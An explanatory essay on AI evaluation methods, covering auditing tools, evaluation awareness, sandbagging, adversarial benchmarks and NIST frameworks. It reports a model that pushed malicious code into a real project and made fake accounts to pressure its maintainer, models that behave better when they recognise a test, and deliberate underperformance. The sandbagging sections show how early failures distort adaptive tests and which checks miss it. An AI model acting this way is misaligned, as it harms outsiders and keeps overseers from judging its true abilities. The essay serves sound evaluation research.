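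Some simulators play a user who wants help, while others test for bad behavior. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction, such as one to test whether the model will hide a mistake from its employer. An auditor model then invents the situation, plays the users and tools, and decides what to try next after each reply. The protocol is adaptive because no person chooses the messages once the audit begins. A judge model scores the transcript.

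Anthropic first tested Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. It has used the tool in its checks of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs developed a later version, *Inspect Petri*, with the UK AI Security Institute's red team. That version includes more than 170 seeds.

A failure found by Petri can show that a model is capable of some behaviour in the situation the auditor invented. If 8 of 111 seeds led to deception, the 7% rate would apply only to that list of seeds, which people wrote to provoke bad behaviour. The auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different message, so a report should count the abandoned attempts.

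Bloom, another Anthropic tool, comes closer to measuring a rate. The researcher describes one behaviour, and the program generates many scenarios to measure how often it appears. Anthropic developed it because evaluations take a long time to write, can end up in training data and become outdated as models improve. But the rate applies only to the kind of scenarios Bloom generates. If 300 of them produce no failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate for such scenarios, provided they are varied enough to count as independent.

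Judge models also make mistakes. When real failures are rare, most of the sessions a judge flags may be false alarms, as with the teams looking for hidden objectives. People therefore need to read the flagged transcripts, and also a random sample of the rest to check for failures the judge missed. The evaluator can find out what the auditor misses by running it on models with planted faults, as with a human team.

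## Systems that recognise a test or answer strategically

A capable model may notice that Petri's auditor has invented the whole situation. If it then behaves better than it would in real use, the audit makes it look safer than it is.

The clues that reveal a test differ between protocols. A system can recognise a fixed item without remembering the answer, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done when its reasoning on a SWE-bench Verified task mentioned hidden tests. Procedurally generated items are new, but their repetition can reveal the test, since an ordinary user is unlikely to send a hundred problems about stickers with the same sentence structure. A system that understands how an adaptive test selects items can answer strategically to get easier ones. In an interactive test, a human tester may seem like an ordinary user at first, but asking for the same forbidden information in several different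 ways reveals the test.

Suppose a shop's chatbot leaks addresses only in conversations it doesn't classify as tests, and in 20% of those. If it classifies 60% of an evaluator's conversations as tests, the evaluator will measure a leak rate of 8%.

### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Researchers usually measure it by showing a model transcripts from tests and from real use, and asking it which are which. The score is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.50.

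Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise a test in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine frontier models scored 0.83 overall, and scores reached 0.95 on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method with 746 transcripts and 20 different questions, such as whether anyone would suffer if the answer were subtly wrong. Each model was scored using the combination of up to five questions that had best revealed its ability on a separate sample. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored highest in its family. Several stronger models have been released since.

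The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the transcripts and questions differ. Needham and colleagues chose their questions using GPT-4.1, and Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that a fixed set like this could understate another model's score by up to 0.08. Every model tested also rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A benchmark that takes its real conversations from one company's models may therefore partly measure how well a system recognises that company's style.

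These scores show what a model can do when asked, but a model may also raise the possibility of a test unprompted. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs when tested for scheming. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned tests in under 1% of runs, but they may have noticed without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from real ones in all six.

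A model that recognises a test, or mentions it, does not necessarily behave differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that detection and behaviour can diverge substantially in open models. If a model recognises 90% of tests but acts the same whether or not it recognises them, the results are still valid. One outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often. That was a reasonable precaution, but the mentions alone couldn't show whether the model's behaviour had changed. To determine that, an evaluator has to vary the evidence that the situation is a test and see whether the model's actions change.

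### The AISI replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did something close to this after an incident in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that involved retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model described the people involved as "personas". *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

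Mythos 5 may have attacked because it took the maintainer for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the scenario from just before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from this summary and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about the maintainer.

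After about four additions of information, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it still continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 additions. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the number of runs in which the model continued to three in 25.

If the model had attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated, strong evidence that the maintainer was real should have made attacks rarer. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument in models' answers about the maintainer, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 treated dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although Anthropic had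 released it in June 2026. The replays can't establish whether the belief caused the attack, because the replayed world was simulated and the model may have noticed.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

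A separate test put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. The rates were much lower for the newer Claude models, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But these models also raised the possibility that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in 2% of runs. Either better training or better recognition of tests could explain the improvement, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which it was.

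GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for a different reason. In 89% of runs, the model stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. A system that suspects its conduct is being judged may behave better than usual, while one that thinks nothing is real may behave worse, so evaluators have to record the two suspicions separately.

### Deliberate underperformance

A system can also hide an ability by deliberately underperforming on a test, which is called sandbagging. This matters most when a high score would have consequences, such as restrictions on a model that can help with cyberattacks. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites earlier work showing that frontier models can underperform selectively when instructed to, and that some do so as part of spontaneous scheming.

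Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is hard to detect because the evaluator often has no independent measure of what the system can do. *Propensities Please* (2026) gave models a motive to underperform by adding a note to each question saying that the model had already answered ten questions correctly, and that models with more than ten right would have a capability removed. An answer counted as sandbagging only if it was wrong and a judge model, after reading the reasoning, found that the mistake was deliberate. This avoids treating honest errors as deception, but it will miss a system whose reasoning doesn't reveal the plan.

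### Missing the first three items of an adaptive test

Three deliberate mistakes lower the score on a fixed 100-item test by three points, but they can lower the score on an adaptive test much more because they also determine which items come next.

Suppose a system has an ability of 2, well above average. The test works like the earlier simulated one, with a discrimination of 1.5 for every item and a starting estimate of 0, except that the bank always has an item whose difficulty equals the current estimate. The system deliberately fails the first three items, then does its best. To remove the effect of luck, the calculation scores each honest answer as the system's probability of being right instead of as 1 or 0.

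| | Honest throughout | First three items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after 3 items | 0.97 | −1.18 |
| Estimate after 10 items | 1.61 | 0.00 |
| Standard error after 10 items | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Items until the standard error is 0.3 | 21 | 29 |
| Estimate at that point | 1.82 | 1.28 |

On a fixed-length test of ten items, a very capable system comes out exactly average. The standard error can't be used to detect this, since it is the same as when the system answers honestly.

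Stopping at a set precision helps somewhat. As the estimate rises, the easy items at the beginning become less informative, so the test runs for eight more items. But it still stops at an estimate of 1.28, more than two standard errors below the true ability. The estimate would take about 80 items to reach 1.8, compared with 20 when the system answers honestly. Under the statistical model, a system with an ability of 2 has only a 1.3% chance of failing the third item, whose difficulty is −0.87, so that failure counts as strong evidence of low ability.

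Researchers have long known about this problem in human tests. Chang and Ying (2008), in *To Weight or Not to Weight*, showed mathematically that early failures can leave an estimate too low unless the test is long enough or its length can vary. Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, found that early mistakes still led to considerable underestimates of able students even after 45 items, while early lucky guesses by weak students caused much less bias. A single wrong answer usually has little lasting effect. In simulations of two short tests in *Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy* (2023), the estimate typically recovered within two or three items.

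People who fail early items on purpose usually hope to get easier questions and a higher score. Gershon and Bergstrom (1995), in *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, studied this strategy on a test that let people correct their answers at the end. Even then, it raised weaker candidates' scores by at most 0.2 units and always lowered able candidates' scores. Sandbagging aims for a low score, so the test's vulnerability to deliberate errors helps it succeed.

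To remedy this, Rulison and Loken use the four-parameter model with d, the highest possible chance of success, set slightly below 1. If d is 0.95, failing the item of difficulty −0.87 pulls an estimate of 2 down only a fifth as strongly as when d is 1. Wiping the system's memory after every item also helps because the system can't tell which items come first, though it could still underperform on all of them.

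### Checks on the pattern of answers

Psychometricians use person-fit statistics to find answer patterns that a test's statistical model makes unlikely. The simplest of these statistics counts Guttman errors, pairs in which someone fails the easier item and solves the harder one. In the simulation, the system usually gets all seven of its honest answers in a ten-item test right. When it does, eight of the 21 pairs of a failed and a solved item are Guttman errors. That isn't very suspicious, because the items all have similar difficulties and an average system could easily produce as many.

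The order of the answers is more revealing. If the ten items were equally hard, the three failures would all come first in only one of 120 tests. A CUSUM chart, which keeps a running total of the differences between actual and expected results, would rise steadily after the third item. *Robust estimation of the latent trait in graded response models* describes such a rise as a sign of "warm-up" in people. A system that remembers earlier items may also be warming up, for example by learning the answer format, so the evaluator should give it the failed items again in a new session.

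On multiple-choice questions, a very low score can be evidence of knowledge. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options gets 25 right on average, and has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting 12 or fewer. A score that low suggests the person knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. Clinicians use this to detect people who fake memory problems. But the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* did not score below chance when researchers told them to underperform. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), one of them, Llama-3-8B, instead picked answers largely by their position in the list. Shuffling the options can expose that habit, though a more capable system could spread its wrong answers evenly across positions.

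None of these checks would catch a system that consistently answered as if its ability were 0, solving the easy items and failing the hard ones. To do this, it would need to judge accurately which items a weaker system finds hard.

### What each remedy leaves open

The most direct remedy is to make the test more realistic. AISI has built a tool on top of Petri that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Tools like this remove the clues their makers know about, but a later model may detect others. Realism also doesn't guarantee that a system will treat a situation as real. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated, even though he or she was a real person on the internet. The incident also shows that using the real world as test material is dangerous.

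Evaluators can also compare test results with records of real use. If a system leaks addresses in 1% of tests and 4% of a random sample of customer conversations, the tests understate how often it leaks them in use. However, these records exist only after release and may contain few of the rare situations that safety tests are meant to cover. For an unreleased model, researchers at OpenAI have proposed taking real conversations with an older model and having the new one write the last reply. When Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues replaced up to nine messages this way, the older model's style still affected how test-like the conversations looked.

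Paired runs come closest to measuring whether a system behaves differently when it recognises a test. The evaluator gives the system the same task with and without a cue, such as a file name containing the word "benchmark", and compares the results. A difference shows that the cue affects behaviour. If there is no difference, recognising a test may not change the system's behaviour, or the system may have recognised both versions from clues they share. Asking the system after each run whether it was a test can help separate these explanations. If it identifies both versions as tests equally often, the comparison reveals little about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. This check relies on honest answers, which a system hiding its abilities may not give.

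## Choosing and combining protocols

An evaluator can choose a protocol based on the claim she wants the result to support. She then has to consider a few practical questions to see whether she can carry it out, usually on too small a budget.

### Six questions

1. Is the claim a comparison, a rate, a limit of ability or a search for unknown failures? To compare systems, give them all the same items, either from a file or from one seed. A rate requires a random sample of real tasks or of a generator's output. Finding a limit goes fastest when difficulty follows the answers. For failures that nobody has described yet, people are the best searchers. An evaluator who wants to make several of these claims will probably need several protocols.
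2. Can the evaluator write down the task population? If she can't, no sample represents it, and she can't estimate a rate yet. She can build the list from live probing and records of use.
3. Can a program check the answers? If not, a generator saves little, because somebody has to mark every new item. A judge model can do the marking if people have first checked its judgements.
4. Do response data from many systems exist? Without them she has no item bank. Someone comparing two systems rarely has reason to build one, since Balkır and colleagues needed about 70 evaluations to recover the cost of calibration.
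5. Does real use involve people? If so, people have to take part somewhere in the evaluation, because a system can do well alone and badly with users, as in Bean and colleagues' medical trial. Official guidance on this is still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on November 24 and invited comments until February 22. (Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with a system's help.)
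6. Will the test be public and repeated? A private test that runs once can be a simple fixed set. One that runs every month needs secret seeds or a budget for new items, plus some unchanged items to keep the scores comparable.

| | Fixed | Procedurally generated | Adaptive | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim it suits best | comparison | rate within a defined family of tasks | limit of ability | unknown failures, effects on users |
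| Task population | a sample or quotas will do | a program has to define it | the bank has to cover it | can be unknown |
| Checking by program | useful | nearly essential | needed for speed, as each score affects the next item | optional |
| Data from many systems | optional | optional | essential for a calibrated bank | unnecessary |
| People in real use | absent | absent | absent | present, if the probers resemble users |
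| Public, repeated use | items leak and saturate | fresh seeds help, but developers can practise | the bank leaks and needs recalibration | sessions are hard to repeat |
| Main cost | writing and checking items | writing and checking the program | calibration | people's time, in every round |
| Main validity risk | memorised or faulty items | tasks unlike the real ones | a wrong statistical model | results that depend on the prober |

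Adaptive testing mostly suits organisations that test many systems on the same question bank. For a small evaluator, a generator with a few difficulty levels is usually a better way to find a system's limit.

### From a failure to a repeatable test

Evaluators often use the protocols in sequence. They find a failure, turn it into a template, generate variants to measure how often it happens, and freeze a subset of the variants to test later versions of the system. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki of NIST described the first part of this sequence, saying that red-teaming findings can inform later evaluations of specific, unanticipated impacts.

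The arithmetic example already covers half the sequence. A person found that System A adds every number in a problem, and the sticker generator then put an irrelevant number into half its problems. Suppose A fails 180 of 200 such problems, and the evaluator keeps 50 of them as a fixed test for future versions.

Each step loses some information. To write the template, the evaluator had to decide what had caused the failure. The prober had tried a brother with stickers and a sister with pencils, but the template includes only the brother, so a later version of A that has learned only to ignore brothers would pass. The template also omits the conversation, in which A's earlier answers may have affected its later ones.

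The 90% failure rate applies only to problems with an irrelevant number. If 5% of textbook problems contain one, A fails about 4.5% of textbook problems because of this fault. The generator can't show how common such problems are in textbooks, so somebody has to go through the textbooks to find out.

Freezing a subset gives up the protection of fresh items, so a developer may fix those 50 problems and little else. If the evaluator freezes only the variants a system failed, and some of those failures were bad luck, the same system will seem to have improved on the next run. She should freeze a random subset instead and run the old version again beside the new one. The subset can only catch faults that somebody has already found, so people need to probe each major version again.

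### Dynabench and the bias of adversarial items

Researchers at Facebook AI and several universities tried much of this sequence on a large scale. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo et al., 2021) describes their website, where people tried to write examples that a language model would get wrong but another person would get right. The model answered at once, and other people checked the apparent errors. Developers could train a stronger model on the results and start another round.

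The platform began with four tasks, including question answering and hate speech detection. People confirmed model errors on 33% to 44% of the examples collected for each task. For hate speech, trained analysts worked through four rounds, and the models' error rate declined. The final model scored 94% on a separate set of diagnostic tests. For about half the entries in the last three rounds, the analysts also wrote a variant by hand, making a small change that reversed the correct label.

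The method was expensive. An example in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), the dataset that Dynabench's inference task built on, cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 in two ordinary datasets. Kiela and colleagues hoped that harder datasets would justify the extra cost by lasting longer.

A more serious objection is that items chosen because one model fails them give a biased test of other models. Suppose three models each score 90% on a set of 1,000 items, and the evaluator keeps only the 100 items that the first model failed. The first model now scores 0%. The second makes unrelated errors, so it fails about ten of the 100 and scores about 90%. The third is closely related to the first, shares 60 of its errors and scores 40%.

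Bowman and Dahl (2021) warned in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that tests built from a target model's failures reward developers for making models that are different without being better. These tests can also omit whole skills, because a skill that the target model has mastered produces no failures to collect.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the bias in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four datasets by removing the items that were easy for an "adversary" model, and did this separately for 18 adversaries. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score 33%. The ranking of the models also changed with the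 adversary. Apart from the weakest models, which were already near the bottom, nearly every model dropped in the ranking when the adversary came from the same pretrained model.

Some of that instability is expected when all the scores are close to chance. But with stronger adversaries, the filter also left more items on which the original human annotators had disagreed, so comparisons between models depended heavily on the most doubtful answer keys.

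There is less evidence on items that people wrote to fool a particular model, as on Dynabench. RoBERTa-Large, the target model in two rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored around chance and the largest ones did better. Phang and colleagues could test only two target models this way and drew no firm conclusion.

Kiela and colleagues anticipated much of the objection. They proposed using several different models as targets, keeping the items from every round, and also testing on good ordinary datasets, but conceded that nobody can account for models that don't exist yet. Using several targets should reduce the bias against any one model, but Phang and colleagues point out that it wouldn't remove the surplus of disputed items. Bowman and Dahl suggest frequent ordinary tests, with occasional contests that measure how hard it is to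 make each system fail. This seems better for comparing systems, because each one is searched for its own failures. Inputs that made one system fail are still worth trying on the others, as long as nobody uses the scores to rank them.

### ARIA and TEVV-Athlon

NIST's ARIA pilot combined prepared prompts, red teaming and field testing on the same applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) uses the prepared prompts to confirm the capabilities that developers claim.

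*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST combined the results. Annotators judged 196 sessions, and 51 red teamers and 19 field testers rated their own sessions. A "measurement tree" averages the answers to each question, summarises these averages for each of three parts, and takes the highest of the three part scores as the overall risk score out of 10.

| Application | Prepared prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
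|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

A different part determined each application's overall score, so leaving out any part would have made one application look safer, which is a good argument for combining protocols. Taking the maximum is cautious, but it means a small, noisy part can determine the result. The meal planner's 6.30 came from only eight prompts. Greenberg and colleagues don't rank the applications, because the scores don't yet account for uncertainty.

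They offer three possible reasons why the meal planner did so much worse on prepared prompts than in the field. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may handle single automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. The detailed scores make the first reason unlikely. On the five questions that annotators answered for both parts, the prepared prompts averaged 6.3 and the field conversations 2.8, so the annotators saw the difference too.

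NIST also wants field testing to show how often, and for whom, an application does good or harm. Nineteen people are far too few for that. Even if none of them had been harmed, the true rate of harm could still have been as high as 15%.

ARIA prescribes the parts of an evaluation, while a newer NIST draft lets organisations choose them. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) was published in August, with comments due by October 6. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". An organisation assembles its own assessment from "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages: articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, synthesise and interrogate. He reports that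 the draft recommends using several complementary methods and warns that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target.

The six questions above would fit into the first two stages. The framework's flexibility suits the variety of AI systems, but two hospitals could both follow it and get results that cannot be compared.

### A hospital choosing between two assistants

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant to answer written questions from patients who have gone home after surgery. It has $30,000 to choose between two products, X and Y. (The prices and results here are invented.)

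The hospital wants both a comparison and a search for dangerous failures. Last year's patient messages provide the task population. A program can check answers to questions about doses but to few others. Nobody has response data from many systems, which rules out a calibrated adaptive test. Patients will use the product, and the hospital will repeat the private test after every update. Staff time costs $100 an hour.

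| Part | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Live probing | 6 people, each with 10 half-hour sessions on X and 10 on Y | $6,000 |
| Generated variants | 20 templates, 20 instances of each | $3,000 |
| Fixed test | 300 of last year's messages, chosen at random | $7,500 |
| Trial with volunteers | 100 people with X, 100 with Y, 100 with the hospital's leaflet | $9,000 |
| Reserve | follow-up tests | $4,500 |

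The probers are two pharmacists, two nurses and two former patients. Half of them test X first and half test Y first. In the fixed test, raters grade the answers without knowing which product wrote them. Because the messages are a random sample, the scores also estimate generalized accuracy for messages of this kind. If X and Y differ in correctness on about 14% of messages, 300 messages give an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 36 times as many. The trial can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points, but it is the only part of the evaluation that shows what patients would do with the advice.

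Before any testing, the hospital writes down what it will do with the results:

1. A product that gives a confirmed dangerous answer goes on hold until its supplier fixes the fault and the product passes new templates of the same kind.
2. The hospital buys a product only if volunteers choose the right action clearly more often with it than with the leaflet.
3. If both products qualify, the trial decides between them. If the trial shows no clear difference, the fixed test decides, and after that the price.
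4. If the trial and the fixed test clearly favour different products, staff check the scoring and read the conversations. If they find no error, the trial wins, because it is closer to real use.

A pharmacist finds that Y approves a cold remedy containing a painkiller that the patient already takes under another name. Staff write five templates about double doses and 15 about milder faults that the probers found in either product. Adding templates would improve the estimate more than adding instances, as the variance formula for generated tasks shows. Half the instances of each template are harmless lookalikes, so a product can't pass by refusing everything. Y approves 18 of the 50 dangerous combinations, and X approves none.

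On the fixed test, Y gets 270 messages right and X gets 252. Y alone is right on 30, and X alone on 12. Y leads by six points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 10. In the trial, 65 people choose the right action with X, 60 with Y and 45 with the leaflet. Both products clearly beat the leaflet, but X's five-point lead over Y has an interval from −8 to 18.

The parts seem to disagree because they measured different things. Double doses may come up in only one or two of the 300 messages, so Y can be better at ordinary questions and still be dangerous. The 18 failures don't show that Y is worse than X overall, because the templates came partly from a search for Y's faults. The hospital uses these failures to apply rule 1, which puts Y on hold.

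Y's supplier delivers a new version. The hospital spends $3,000 of the reserve on 20 new double-dose templates, each with ten dangerous combinations, and $1,250 on grading the new version's answers to the 300 messages. If Y makes no dangerous mistake and keeps its lead, it wins under rule 3. Otherwise the hospital buys X. Even after 200 safe answers, the upper limit on Y's failure rate for such questions would be 1.5% if every instance were independent, and 14% if all ten instances of a template always had the same result. The hospital has no money left to repeat the trial, so it has to assume that the fix didn't make Y harder for patients to use.

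### What a report must state

Whatever the protocol, readers need the exact claim, the version of the system, the harness settings and a list of what the evaluator didn't test. For tasks with tools or several turns, Xuan and colleagues also want evaluators to specify which parts of the record count as evidence and how to score them. For example, an agent that finishes a task after deleting someone's files may deserve a different score from one that finishes it without doing so. The other details to report depend on the protocol.

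- Fixed: the source of the items and who checked them, the number of items and related groups, the version of the set, who has had access to it, and each system's result on each item.
- Procedurally generated: the code, the distribution of every parameter, the rules for rejecting draws, the numbers of templates and instances, and the seeds, or a hash if they have to stay secret for now.
- Adaptive: the systems that calibrated the bank and when they did so, the statistical model and how well it fits, the starting estimate, the rules for choosing items and stopping, and the range of difficulty that the bank covers.
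- Interactive: who the probers were, their instructions, time and access, the definition of a failure, the number of sessions including uneventful ones, how far the judges agreed, and how often each finding recurred on a rerun.
- Combined: the result of each part on its own, the rule for combining them, and whether the evaluator wrote that rule before seeing the results.
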